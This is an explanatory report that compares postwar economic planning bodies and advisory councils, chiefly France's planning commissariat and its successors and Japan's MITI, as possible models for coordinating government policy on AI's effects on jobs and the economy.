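# Economic planning bodies and advisory councils as models for coordinating a national AI transition

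## Planning and advisory bodies, and how to judge them

Economic planning bodies and advisory councils are public organisations that study a whole economy, or one large problem that runs through it, and either steer policy or advise policymakers. Governments have set them up since the 1940s. France founded a planning commissariat in 1946, the United States ran a commission on automation in the 1960s, and Britain has a committee that monitors its climate targets. In 2025 and 2026 governments added councils, units and commissions for artificial intelligence (AI). These newer bodies deal with AI transition policy, meaning the measures across departments that prepare for and respond to AI's effects on work, income, public finances, education, infrastructure and safety. Whether the older bodies are useful models for the newer ones depends on what they managed to change, how free they were to disagree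 with ministers, and how well they anticipated what was coming.

### Why one department is not enough

A fall in entry-level hiring illustrates the difficulty. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, leaving the exposed group about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. This happened mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The economists found no widespread job loss across the economy, and they call the pattern descriptive because the data cannot show how much of it AI caused.

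Several departments would have to act on a fall like that. Labour officials see the vacancies disappear. Education ministers decide what colleges teach and how many apprenticeships the state supports. Tax rules affect the cost of employing a beginner compared with buying software, and the treasury loses revenue when fewer people earn wages. Welfare officials support young people whose short work histories limit what they can claim. Competition officials may have to ask whether a few large firms are gaining an advantage because only they can afford the best systems. Even if each department does its own part well, the overall response can fail, for instance if colleges expand courses for jobs that employers have stopped offering. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, documents a similar fall in early-career employment and estimates that monetary policy may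 account for up to a quarter of it, so diagnosing the problem also involves the central bank.

In November 2026 Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP, asked the British work and pensions secretary what discussions had taken place with Cabinet colleagues about AI and entry-level jobs. Andrew Western's reply for the department, recorded in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), listed a new AI Economics Institute with £23 million of funding, AI training for more than 400,000 young people, apprenticeships, a taskforce under the Minister for AI, and jobs expected from data centres that receive government help. He mentioned no discussion between ministers. The institute will study labour-market shocks and the taskforce will drive the overall AI strategy, but he did not say who would decide what to do if entry-level jobs became scarce.

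In *Institutions to promote pro-productivity policies* (2015), Gary Banks, who chaired Australia's Productivity Commission from 1998 to 2012, described a general problem with how governments organise themselves. A ministry for industry or transport gathers good information about its own part of the economy but can end up as that part's sponsor. Finance ministries take a wider view, but they have limited staff and do not take part in every decision. The Pissarides Review, a three-year British research programme on work and automation hosted by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), reached a similar conclusion about AI and recommended a dedicated unit at the centre of government, according to IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026). The Australian Government, replying to a Senate committee on AI, called for coordination to extend beyond ministries to industry,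 unions and civil society. A coordination body is an organisation whose job is to get several ministries, and often firms and unions, to act on a shared plan or analysis.

### What the bodies can do

It is more useful to ask what a planning or advisory body can do than to sort it by form, because the same label can cover very different bodies. Most surveys sort by form. Banks described eleven kinds, from private think tanks to the research units of central banks. The OECD's *Pro-productivity institutions at work* has three: government advisory councils, standing inquiry bodies and temporary taskforces. The OECD's table of advisory councils includes Germany's independent panel of economists, an agency inside the US president's executive office, and a Slovak board under the economics ministry.

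Some planning bodies control investment funds, import licences or cheap credit, so they can reward firms that cooperate. The main examples are France's commissariat and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry in their early decades. France used indicative planning, which sets shared forecasts and targets for an economy and relies on persuasion and incentives rather than orders. Japanese officials made heavy use of administrative guidance, in which they directed firms informally, without legal orders, and could grant or withhold favours. These powers do not always last. Banks noted that several of today's strategy units, a type that includes France Stratégie, replaced planning institutions that had a more directive role.

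Official forecasters have no favours to grant. Their modern form is the fiscal council, an independent public body that forecasts or assesses the public finances and publishes the results. The council has influence over a finance minister because a minister who prefers a more optimistic figure has to explain why.

Inquiry bodies take one policy question at a time and hear evidence on it in public. A productivity commission is a permanent inquiry body. Australia's Productivity Commission calls for submissions, usually publishes a draft report and holds hearings on it, and then sends a final report to the treasurer. Councils of employers, unions and ministers, by contrast, exist to strike bargains. Employers' and workers' organisations are called "social partners" when they take part in making policy. According to Banks, such councils help build agreement about what the problem is but are weaker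 on reforms with clear losers, such as changes to labour-market rules. That is a serious reservation for anyone who wants to use one for AI and jobs.

A monitoring body checks progress towards a target set in law, as Britain's Climate Change Committee does. It can report that the government is off course without reopening the debate over the target. At the other extreme, a one-off commission reports and dissolves, as the American automation commission of 1964 to 1966 and Denmark's and Norway's productivity commissions of the 2010s did. A temporary body costs little and poses little threat to later governments, but no one is left to follow up on its advice. It also has no time to build its own economic models or a reputation, which Banks counted among the main advantages of a standing body.

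Few real bodies fit a single type, and most are advisory councils because they analyse and recommend but cannot issue orders, spend or regulate. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) also sorted possible AI institutions by purpose, into coordinators, analysers, developers and investigators. Stix warned that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early choices constrain what governments can do later.

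### Influence, independence and foresight

A body's influence is the difference between what governments or firms decide and what they would have decided without it. Nobody can observe what they would have decided, so the usual measure is the share of recommendations that a government accepts, which Banks called a basic indicator of influence. *How Can We Make Independent Public Policy Institutions a Less Fragile Species?* (Rosenberg, 2025) cites figures from New Zealand's Productivity Commission showing that governments agreed to between 51% and over 90% of its recommendations, depending on the inquiry.

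An advisory body can achieve a high acceptance rate with timid advice, since a body that recommends only what ministers already intend can have every recommendation accepted without changing policy. Banks recalled that Australia's commission, after some early rejections, began to offer fall-back options beside its first choice. That may have made its advice better or more cautious, but the acceptance rate would rise either way. Ministers can also accept a recommendation and never carry it out. In other cases the rate understates a body's influence, since later Australian governments often adopted proposals on industry assistance that an earlier one had turned down.

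A body can influence policy without making a recommendation. The Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'* summarises a University College London study of seven parliamentary committees between 1997 and 2010. Governments implemented a third of the recommendations that called for significant change. The researchers thought the committees' main effect might be that ministers and officials asked themselves beforehand how a decision would look under questioning. A decision that ministers announced and then changed after receiving advice is a better sign of influence than any implementation rate. Such cases are rare, partly because a tactful body gives its advice before the announcement.

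Economic growth under planners, which admirers of planning often cite, may have other causes. Suppose that countries with war damage to repair and foreign technology to copy grow three percentage points a year faster than others, and that only those countries set up planning bodies. Planned economies will then outgrow the rest by three points a year even if the planners achieve nothing. *Why We Learn Nothing from Regressing Economic Growth on Policies* (Rodrik 2012) argues more generally that when governments choose policies in response to economic conditions, a statistical link between policy and growth cannot show whether the policy succeeded or failed.

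A body is independent if it can choose its methods, reach findings and publish them without those in power being able to stop or punish it. One can test this by reading the statute to see who may direct or dismiss the members, or by looking for published findings that embarrassed the government. The most popular test is whether the body survives changes of government, which people also treat as a sign of influence. Banks, for example, thought successive governments' support for Australia's commission was perhaps the strongest indication of its perceived value.

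A council's long survival may only show that it never annoyed anybody, and a candid council may not last. New Zealand's Planning Council, a general economic adviser that began work in 1977, fell out over the direction of economic policy with the Treasury, which both funded it and had a seat on its board. The government abolished the council in 1991 on the Treasury's recommendation. Ten years earlier, an observer quoted by Rosenberg had warned that the council's right to publish might turn out to be "the right to self-destruct". But early closure does not prove that a body was candid. Another New Zealand institute closed after three years because it could not win enough research contracts.

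Statutory protections can also be misleading. Only New Zealand's governor-general could remove a member of its Productivity Commission, and only for just cause. But the coalition that took office in late 2023 closed the whole commission about three months later, despite its high acceptance rates.

Foresight is how well a body anticipates developments, judged by its forecasts, its warnings and the options it prepared in time. Forecasts are the easiest of these to score. If a body predicts growth of 2% in each of three years and the outcomes are 1%, 2% and 3%, its average error is zero, so it does not lean towards optimism or pessimism. The average size of its errors, which is a better measure of accuracy, is two thirds of a percentage point. Either figure means little unless it is compared with the results of other forecasters who had the same information.

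A forecast can be accurate and still miss what matters. Someone who correctly predicted total American employment since 2022 could have overlooked the young workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. A useful warning can make the body that issued it look foolish, because a government that heeds it may prevent the event. Good monitoring is also easily mistaken for foresight. *The AI and employment in Australia report* (2026), from Australia's employment department (DEWR), sets out a framework for tracking AI's effect on jobs, which the department says is not for forecasting.

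For AI, the options a body has ready may matter more than its central forecast. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) says the evidence does not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. Plans for several outcomes would be worth having under that uncertainty, but forecast error statistics do not measure the value of plans that were never needed.

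### Seven questions about design

The same seven questions apply to every case, whatever its type:

1. What is its legal basis? A government can end a body that rests on a decree with another decree, but it usually needs a vote to end a statutory one.
2. Who appoints its leaders, and who can dismiss them? A minister who can remove a chair at will has little need to censor a report.
3. Who funds it? A government can weaken a body by leaving its budget alone while costs rise.
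4. Who picks the questions? Whoever sets the agenda can keep a subject off it.
5. Who sits on it? Experts may find it easier to agree on an analysis, while employers and unions can bring their members along.
6. What can it allocate or compel? Ministries and firms have more reason to cooperate with a body that can give or refuse them something.
7. Must the government answer it? A duty to respond, meaning a legal obligation to answer advice in public by a deadline (often called "comply or explain"), makes silence harder.

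These criteria are guesses about what matters, and a body that scores well on paper may achieve nothing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring the written AI policies of seven countries and the European Union, but states explicitly that the method does not estimate outcomes. Much of the thinking about advisory bodies also comes from insiders. Banks ran one commission, Rosenberg sat on another until it closed, and both want such bodies to last.

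Their evidence on law and money is still fairly concrete. Banks remembered several occasions when Australia's commission was so unpopular with interest groups that a government might gladly have abolished it. Ministers could do so under the statute, but they had to make a case that would win wider support. Canada's Economic Council and an Australian counterpart had no such protection, and governments abolished both easily, although Banks thought their work significant. Rosenberg calls control through funding "influence by starvation". New Zealand's commission went without a budget increase for its first decade and had to cut back its own research.

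Specialists disagree on the fourth question. Banks wanted the government to choose the subjects of formal inquiries, arguing that ministers who ask a question are obliged to listen to the answer, and that a commission free to comment on anything would soon bring about its own end. The OECD takes nearly the opposite view, that freedom to decide the content and scope of the work appears fundamental to effectiveness. Which approach is better probably depends on whether a body is judged by its influence on decisions or by its foresight. Inquiries requested by the government are more likely to lead to decisions, but ministers seldom commission work on problems they have not noticed, where foresight would be most valuable. Australia compromised by letting ministers choose the inquiries and letting the commission start its own research, which the commission limited to findings rather than formal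 recommendations.

How close a body should be to ministers is a similar problem. The OECD observes that bodies outside government can concentrate on long-term issues and face less pressure from vested interests, while those close to a ministry have more chance to shape policy. The choice is harder for a coordination body than for a pure adviser, because a coordination body has to work directly with the departments it coordinates. Stix adds that the parties with the most resources are likely to dominate any common position, and in most governments that would mean the finance ministry.

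## France's planning commissariat, 1946 to 2026

France founded its planning commissariat partly to satisfy the United States. During the war, French officials had listed the emergency supplies the country would need from abroad after liberation. The French mission negotiating for aid in Washington then needed a more systematic account of the government's plans and needs. In January 1946 Charles de Gaulle, who headed the provisional government, merged the agencies doing this work into a General Planning Commissariat and put Jean Monnet, the chief negotiator in Washington, in charge. The American economist Charles Kindleberger noted in *French Planning* (1967) that the commissariat issued its first publication in English as well as French, with Congress in mind.

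Monnet answered to the head of government, not to a minister, so the commissariat had no ministry's programmes to defend. It also stayed small. In the early 1960s it had at most 35 professionals and 140 staff in all, and its economists overlapped with the Treasury's. An office that size could not write a plan for a whole economy by itself, so it had to persuade ministries and firms to supply the figures and much of the thinking. They were probably more willing to help because it was too small to take over their work.

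The First Plan, often called the Monnet Plan, covered 1947 to 1950, and the government later extended it to 1952 to match the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe. Its slogan was "Modernization or decadence". Monnet's staff concentrated on coal, electricity, steel, cement, farm machinery and transport, and added fuels and fertilisers when the plan was extended. The state owned the coal mines, the electricity industry and the railways and could expand them directly. The steel companies were private, but they received public capital on condition that they merged, and they knew the government might nationalise them too.

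### Making the Fourth Plan

By the Fourth Plan (1962 to 1965), the commissariat was planning the whole economy, and the procedure took at least three years.

Preparing a plan began with choosing a target growth rate for national output. Officials from the commissariat and the Treasury compared several annual rates, such as 3%, 4.5% and 6%, and consulted the Economic and Social Council, an assembly of almost 200 intellectuals and representatives of interest groups. For the Fourth Plan, the experts proposed 5% and the council pushed for more, so the government settled on 5.5%, which would raise total growth over four years from about 22% to about 24%. The government then issued a directive to the commissariat that added its other objectives, such as regional balance, housing or education.

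Next, twenty-two "vertical" commissions each dealt with one sector, from steel to fisheries, and five "horizontal" ones dealt with matters affecting all sectors, such as manpower and finance. They set up working parties as they saw fit, and the commission for manufacturing industries alone had sixty. About 3,000 people took part, more than eighty for every professional on the commissariat's staff. The finance ministry's forecasters estimated the national accounts for the plan's final year, and a research centre on consumption estimated how spending on each type of good would change as incomes rose. Each commission used these figures to work out targets for its own industry.

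The targets then had to fit together, since one industry's output is another's raw material. Suppose households and exporters want 80 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes a fifth of a tonne of steel. If the commissions plan for only 80 and 50, both industries will run short. Adding what each industry needs from the other raises the targets to 90 each. Repeating the calculation raises them to 98 and 95, then to 99 each, until they settle at 100 each. The French planners did this for the whole economy with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The commissions and the commissariat passed them back and forth until the targets were consistent.

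The finished draft went to the Economic and Social Council and to a High Planning Council of about sixty ministers and heads of national bodies, including the employers' federation and the unions. Parliament was consulted last, if at all. Governments had adopted the First and Third Plans by administrative order, without a parliamentary vote. The Fourth Plan went to parliament, where a heated debate led to some changes in favor of farmers and regional projects. Because of that experience, the government submitted the Fifth Plan earlier, before its contents were final.

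### Credit and favours

The plan set targets for industries but did not tell any firm what to produce. Firms still had reasons to cooperate, because the state controlled much of the money. Kindleberger reported that at its peak the national government accounted for two-fifths of national income and half of gross investment. The state owned the main commercial banks and insurance companies, and a public institution invested the nation's savings deposits. The state also had the francs that French buyers had paid for goods sent as American aid. The private capital market worked poorly, so a firm that wanted to grow faster than its own profits allowed usually had to ask the state for funds. Officials could also offer tax relief or flexibility on price controls. Some firms exchanged letters with the ministries, in which the firm stated its investment plans and the ministries listed what they would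 do in return.

These levers weakened as the economy recovered. Public funds and bank credit covered 61% of the steel industry's gross investment under the First Plan and 11% under the Third, which ended in 1961. Firms were financing more investment from profits, and the capital market had revived. The planners regained some influence when inflation squeezed profits in 1963 and 1964, but the squeeze also made firms less keen to expand. Control over credit could steer firms that wanted to invest and lacked funds, but it could do little to make reluctant firms invest.

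Parts of the state also ignored the plan. Early versions of the Fourth Plan left out France's nuclear deterrent. The commissariat opposed a road tunnel under Mont Blanc and preferred a cheaper route, but the government overrode it. Parliament could approve a plan and then refuse to fund its public works. Some nationalised companies guarded their autonomy better than private firms did, and the director of the state-owned carmaker Renault maintained that it was run like a private business. Kindleberger concluded that the planners had to persuade nationalised industries as much as command them.

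### Shared forecasts and dispersed knowledge

Many planners believed that a plan could raise investment, even without funding, by reducing uncertainty. A steelmaker's expansion is profitable only if carmakers and builders buy more steel, and carmakers expand only if they expect enough steel, electricity and customers. If each waits for the others, nobody invests, even though all would gain by investing together. The commissions gave these firms a consistent set of forecasts and let them hear one another's plans. The forecast might then come true partly because firms believed it. Kindleberger thought this was perhaps the most powerful effect of French planning, and compared the meetings to "a revivalist prayer meeting".

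Friedrich Hayek had already made the main objection to planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns particular places and moments, such as a ship with room to spare or a machine standing idle, and nobody can send it to a central office as statistics. Prices coordinate people's decisions instead. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why. Hayek was mainly attacking central direction of a whole economy, which France never attempted after the war. But he also rejected planning by organised industries, a halfway arrangement closer to the French commissions, because he thought it amounted to monopoly.

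The planners replied that prices mostly reflect current scarcity, while a manager deciding whether to build a steel mill needs to know what demand will be when it opens years later. Most goods have no market for trading that far ahead. Pierre Massé, who ran the commissariat from 1959 to 1966, therefore presented the plan as market research for the whole economy that would supplement prices. The commissions got their information from the managers who had it, and firms that knew better than the forecast remained free to ignore it.

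This is a better reply to Hayek's argument about knowledge than to his argument about monopoly. Kindleberger observed that information reduces uncertainty but collusion reduces it more thoroughly. Managers who meet to discuss a target for their industry can easily turn it into a quota for each firm, after which nobody needs to cut costs or take customers from a rival. Several economists thought foreign competition had prevented this in France, and Kindleberger saw it as a virtue of the French system that it never removed the uncertainty of foreign trade. In Japan, by contrast, aggressive competitors rushed to expand in 1960 as soon as the government announced a ten-year target.

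A shared forecast also spreads its errors to every firm that uses it. Suppose ten firms each estimate demand, and half guess two points too high and half two points too low. The industry builds roughly the right capacity. If all ten instead rely on an official estimate that is two points too high, they all build too much. Pooling is worthwhile only if the common forecast is considerably better than the separate ones, so the theory depends on how good the planners' forecasts were.

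### Did the plans work?

The forecasts were mixed. Under the First Plan, the planners underestimated the growth of electricity demand, which Kindleberger thought should be among the easiest things to forecast. Under the Second Plan, which ran from 1954 to 1957, industry reached four-year targets in two years, while the commissariat tried to hold back steel. The planners underestimated the car industry, and the state coal company and the European Coal and Steel Community overestimated coal. The Third Plan gave France six years to bring its foreign payments back into balance, but it took nine months after a devaluation and budget cuts in December 1958.

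The planners also overestimated how readily people in poorer regions such as Brittany would move for work, and they did not foresee the North African, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian workers who arrived instead. According to Kindleberger, they underestimated how much productivity would rise as the economy modernised. These errors largely cancelled out, so total growth was close to the projections even though the planners had misjudged its sources. A body that forecasts AI's effects could similarly predict total employment correctly while misjudging the changes that produce it.

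Stanislaw Wellisz of Columbia University, commenting on Kindleberger's paper, thought that weighing opinions was futile and proposed statistical tests. One study compared the planners' implied forecast for 1963 with three mechanical forecasts, including a simple projection of total output and a projection from old input-output tables. The plan's forecast was substantially closer to the outcome, as measured by an index of forecast error. This could mean that the planners foresaw events or that the government made the plan come true, so the study ranked sixteen sectors by how closely they fulfilled the plan and by how much they relied on public money. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 means identical order. The correlation between fulfilling the plan and how much sectors financed their own investment was -0.59. Both correlations were statistically significant, and sectors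 that were easier to predict did not fulfil the plan more closely.

This is the best evidence in the exchange that the planners had influence, and it suggests that their influence depended largely on public funding. But it covers only sixteen sectors, and in those that relied on public funds, the same officials may have shaped both the target and the investment. Hitting a target also does not show that the target was sensible. If the plan had allocated investment well, sectors that overshot it should have earned lower returns, and sectors that fell short should have earned higher ones. Wellisz suggested checking this, but the published figures were too coarse.

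Kindleberger gave French planning high marks on growth but did not credit it with causing that growth, because the two occurred together and nobody could establish a causal link. France started the postwar period with a large technological lag, which left plenty of room to catch up. Farm workers moved to industry, women took paid jobs and immigrants arrived. The economist Angus Maddison attributed French growth to demand management and thought planning had little to do with it. West Germany and Italy had similar booms, and West Germany had no French-style plan.

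The researcher John Despres tried to get around this by comparing capital-output ratios, the amount of capital an economy uses for each unit of output. Britain and France invested at roughly the same rate, but France had the lower ratio, which Despres took as proof that planning had directed investment to better uses. Kindleberger answered that British firms might simply have been less efficient, or that the two countries might have needed different goods or used different technologies.

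Massé also noted that the plan combined predictions with objectives, so missing a projection was not in itself a failure, and judging each shortfall was partly subjective. That is reasonable, since a government may properly aim higher than it expects to reach. But it makes the planning body hard to hold to account, because its head can defend any missed figure as either an ambition or a forecast that events overtook. Publishing forecasts and objectives separately would avoid this problem.

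### Unions, parliament and the Treasury

In 1977 Stephen Cohen, an American scholar of planning, drew lessons from France in *Recent Developments in French Planning*, a study for the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress. He distinguished the published plan, which contained forecasts and consistent targets for the whole economy, from the continuing relationship between senior officials and the managers of large firms, who bargained over credit, permits and investment. This bargaining could continue without the plan, and the consultations that made the plan appear democratic had little bearing on it.

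Unions and parliament therefore had little say in the decisions that mattered. Kindleberger gives a somewhat different account of the unions, saying that they refused to join the commissions on a substantial scale in order to keep their freedom of action. Both accounts can be true, since a union that joined would have had to defend the result to its members, including any wage restraint, while the investment decisions were made elsewhere. The unions' absence also hurt the planners, who counted on working hours not falling. Where labour was scarce, workers could bargain for more time off, and state-owned Renault gave its workers a fourth week of holiday. Parliament saw a draft only after three years of negotiation, when it was hard to amend without making its figures inconsistent.

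Cohen also found that the plans failed to bind short-term policy, and Kindleberger's chronology supports this. The Third Plan aimed for growth of about 5% a year from 1958, but the government turned to restraint to deal with inflation and the payments deficit, and growth fell to about 1%. An interim plan for 1960 and 1961 had to make up the loss. Under the Fourth Plan, pressure on wages and prices grew until the Treasury imposed stabilisation measures in September 1963. The commissariat had little say in monetary and budget policy, but planners shared the blame, since their push for expansion helped create the inflation that the Treasury then had to stop.

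Cohen advised the United States to keep any planning body small. French experience gives some support for this, because a small staff has to draw on other people's expertise and poses little threat to ministries. But the commissariat was most effective when it was small and also influenced who received scarce capital, and by 1977 it had lost most of that influence. A country that set up a small planning body without such influence would get an advisory council. Belgium adopted planning on the French model in 1959, and Britain's National Economic Development Council also drew on that model.

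### From the Plan to France Stratégie

The commissariat lasted decades longer than its planning method. Oil shocks in the 1970s upset its projections, and in the 1980s French governments gave up most of their direct control over credit. The last plan France adopted, the tenth, covered 1989 to 1992. Officials prepared an eleventh, but no government adopted it.

In 2006 a decree replaced the commissariat with a Centre for Strategic Analysis, which advised the government and published its studies. The centre became the General Commission for Strategy and Foresight in 2013 and took the name France Stratégie in 2014, without any change to its legal basis. It stayed under the prime minister throughout and continued the old commissariat's research, but did not produce a plan.

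As early as 2018, the labour minister and the minister for digital affairs requested a report on AI and work, which France Stratégie's *Bane or Boon* (2018) summarises. Two economists, Salima Benhamou and Lionel Janin, studied banking, transport and healthcare. They expected AI to affect skilled and unskilled jobs alike, and thought that professional drivers would eventually start to lose their jobs. They recommended training, stronger job security in the sectors most at risk, and research to help firms and workers anticipate changes. Their warning about skilled work has held up well, but their judgement that the change would not differ much from the arrival of the internet now looks less certain.

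In 2020, during the pandemic, President Emmanuel Macron's government left France Stratégie in place and created a second body, a High Commission for Planning under the centrist politician François Bayrou. It had the old name but very few resources. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found in a report that the commission's lack of its own powers and money had restricted its work, and that it had missed its chance with France 2030, a large state investment programme. Monnet had used public investment to give planning influence, but Bayrou's commission had no comparable control over France 2030, the main investment programme of its time.

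When the government planned to merge the two bodies, a Sénat budget note described the effects of the government's reorganisation of advisory bodies as very uncertain. By the time the merger took place in May 2025, Bayrou was prime minister and Clément Beaune, a former minister, headed both bodies. The merged body's work programme (Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan, 2025) presented the merger mostly as a reunification with the legacy of 1946.

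### The High Commission and its critics

The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2025-450 du 23 mai 2025* (2025) turned the merged body into the High Commission for Strategy and Planning. Its task is to coordinate the state's long-term studies and planning work and to inform government choices. It also leads a network of seven advisory bodies on subjects such as pensions, health insurance and digital policy. The decree gives it a weaker position than Monnet's commissariat had on most of the seven design questions.

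| Question | Commissariat, 1946 to the early 1960s | High Commission since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decree | Decree, which the government can amend by another decree |
| Appointment and dismissal | The government chose the commissioner | The Council of Ministers appoints the head by decree, with no fixed term |
| Funding | State budget | The prime minister's services manage its money |
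| Choice of questions | Government directive, after talks on the growth rate | Annual programme that the prime minister approves, after proposals from parliament, employers and unions |
| Members | Small staff and up to 3,000 outsiders, with unions mostly absent | Staff, outside experts and working groups that include employers and unions |
| Powers | Influence over public credit, aid funds and tax relief | A claim to information from state bodies, but no funds to allocate |
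| Duty to respond | None, though parliament voted on some plans | None |

The decree protects the High Commission's publications better than it protects the High Commission itself. The High Commission must make its reports public, and its head has editorial responsibility for them. It also sends an annual report to the president, the prime minister and parliament. In November 2026 Beaune used this freedom to address subjects that divide French parties. Boursorama's *Dépenses sociales* (2026) reports a High Commission note that called for savings on pensions and unemployment insurance, including automatic adjustment of pensions. Ministers are not required to respond to the note.

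In June 2026 sixteen members of the lower house proposed to abolish the High Commission from January 2027. Tryzna, Juvin and colleagues (2026), in *Proposition de loi portant sur la suppression du Haut-commissariat*, argued that it had produced no concrete results, that its studies largely duplicated those of ministries and independent institutions, and that a central strategy body relieves ministries of the duty to think ahead. The finance committee had voted for abolition in November 2025, but the measure was later dropped from the budget. The High Commission is open to the charge of duplication partly because it has no money or powers, and so competes with every other producer of reports. One argument for keeping a central body is that ministries cannot easily coordinate one another.

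France does have an office for that kind of coordination, but it works on the environment. The General Secretariat for Ecological Planning, created in 2022 under the prime minister, checks that ministries' policies are consistent with the state's ecological strategies and prepares the government's replies to its climate council. Its 2026 budget allows 26 posts, fewer than the number of professionals who worked under Monnet's successors. In a budget report for the National Assembly, the rapporteur did not dispute the quality of the secretariat's work but wanted to move it to the environment ministry, and complained that governments respond to events by creating more small bodies. The move would save some administration but remove the secretariat's main advantage, since an environment ministry has no authority over transport or finance.

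### Work on AI in 2026

The High Commission's part in French AI policy has mostly been to carry out studies and hold meetings. Its official diary for December 2025 lists a meeting between Beaune and the co-chairs of the national council on AI and digital affairs, and another later that week with the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff (Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan, 2025). In May 2026, according to the Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan's *Agenda prévisionnel de M. Clément Beaune* (2026), it presented a paper by Thomas Matagne that called for a European strategy on self-driving vehicles, and it held a conference on them the following week. Driving was one of the jobs that France Stratégie had flagged in 2018. In October the health-insurance council in the High Commission's network sought a contractor to run workshops on scenarios for AI in healthcare.

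It also ran a national foresight exercise from October 2025 to June 2026. The Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan's *France 2035, France 2050* places the exercise in the tradition of Monnet. Business and social leaders, civil servants and artists took part. The exercise looks ten and twenty-five years ahead, much further than the old four-year plans. Participants did not leave with credit or targets for their own industries, so firms lacked the practical reason they had in 1950 for sending their best people to a steel commission.

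Much of the economic analysis of AI and jobs has come from elsewhere. In a June 2026 paper, the Direction générale du Trésor (2026), the Treasury's economic directorate, compared published estimates and judged that AI could change total employment through several channels but that the effect was still relatively small. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2026) records an April hearing on what, if anything, could be anticipated about AI and the labour market. The witnesses included Axelle Arquié of CEPII, an international economics centre in the High Commission's network, along with a Bank of France researcher and a forecaster from the unemployment insurance fund. The network gives the High Commission access to expertise on AI without a large staff of its own, much as the commissariat once relied on the finance ministry's forecasters.

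Ministers control the AI programmes. In September 2026, the labour and economy ministers presented "Impulsion IA 2027", a plan with twelve measures and €80 million to inform, train or support more than 30 million people by 2027 (Le Monde Informatique, *Le gouvernement lance un plan pour former à l'IA*). That is less than €3 per person, so most can expect little more than an online introduction. Other measures aim to anticipate how occupations will change and to strengthen talks between employers and unions, tasks that the 2025 decree also gives to the High Commission in general terms. When senators questioned the government on its AI strategy in November, Le Hénanff answered (Molierac, 2026, *Souveraineté et emplois*).

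## Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry

France's planners could influence firms as long as they had a say in who received public credit, but other parts of the state held the money. Japan put forecasting, bargaining with firms and control over several scarce resources into one ministry, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which existed from 1949 until the government reorganised it as the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001.

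Nobody designed MITI as a planning body. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), the political scientist Chalmers Johnson traced it to a commerce ministry created in 1925 that became the Ministry of Munitions during the war, and he attributed many of its powers to the unintended results of fights between ministries. Officials who had run the wartime economy stayed on, and until 1976 every vice-minister, the ministry's top career official, came from that generation.

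These officials' greatest power came from a shortage of dollars. In 1949 Japan fixed the yen at 360 to the dollar. At that rate, firms and consumers wanted more foreign goods than the country's exports could pay for, so the government had to ration foreign currency. MITI issued the permits, whereas a council could only have advised on who should receive the dollars.

### Rationing foreign currency

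Okazaki and Korenaga (1999), in *The Foreign Exchange Allocation Policy in Postwar Japan*, reconstructed how the government allocated foreign currency for imports. A law of December 1949 concentrated foreign currency in the government, the Bank of Japan and authorised banks. Every quarter, and later every half-year, officials estimated how much Japan would earn abroad, MITI drafted an import budget, and a committee of ministers approved it. Firms could freely import goods on an automatic list until the money for the whole list ran out. For every other good, MITI set a separate amount, announced the rules for sharing it, took applications and issued certificates that were valid for four months. In the first half of 1954 the automatic list made up only 13% of the budget.

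The certificates were valuable because imports were scarce. In 1955 the average truck sold in Japan for 4.5 times what an imported one cost after tariffs, and the average car for 2.8 times, though the imported and domestic vehicles may have differed. Certificate holders could keep part of the difference. This encouraged lobbying. The official who ran the budget section in the 1950s recalled receiving petitions every day from members of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

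MITI protected itself by publishing the rules in advance and applying them fairly mechanically. For wool in early 1950, it shared 70% of the money among spinning firms according to their capacity and 30% according to their exports. An odder rule, in 1953 and 1954, gave exporting shipbuilders currency to import raw sugar, which they sold to refiners at the high domestic price. The profit let them cut the price of their ships, so Japanese sugar buyers subsidised foreign shipowners. The International Monetary Fund criticised the scheme, and Japan ended it in 1955.

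Fixed rules reduced favouritism, but they also gave firms a reason to build more capacity. Suppose ten spinners of equal size share a fixed amount of wool in proportion to their capacity. If one spinner doubles its capacity, its share rises from 10% to about 18%. If all ten do, each is back at 10%, and half the machines stand idle if there was only enough wool for the original ones. MITI had chosen capacity as a criterion to spread the work evenly, not to encourage building. But Okazaki and Korenaga found that investment in wool spinning rose with the value of the permits attached to each unit of capacity, and that this link was statistically stronger than the one with ordinary profits.

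MITI also controlled access to foreign technology. Under a 1950 law on foreign capital, a Japanese firm needed MITI's approval to license a foreign patent or form a joint venture with a foreign company. According to Johnson, officials routinely pressed the foreign seller to lower its royalties and approved a technology only when they judged the industry ready for it.

### Guidance, councils and second careers

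These permits gave force to MITI's administrative guidance. When steel prices fell in 1958, MITI advised steelmakers to cut output from March and reduced the foreign currency available for steel and its raw materials. A steelmaker that ignored the advice would have had trouble getting enough ore and scrap. Johnson writes that firms that responded to the government's signals got easier access to capital, tax breaks and approval for technology imports. Firms could refuse, and Honda and Sony succeeded without close ties to the government, but Johnson thought there were few such cases.

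MITI also consulted the firms it guided, through deliberation councils of business leaders, former officials and experts. *Economic Security and the Revival of Industrial Policy in Japan* (Armstrong and Urata, 2026) describes the councils as the way industry took part in major decisions. They resembled the French commissions, except that the officials involved could issue or withhold permits. MITI staffed the councils and set their agenda, and people outside business had little part in them.

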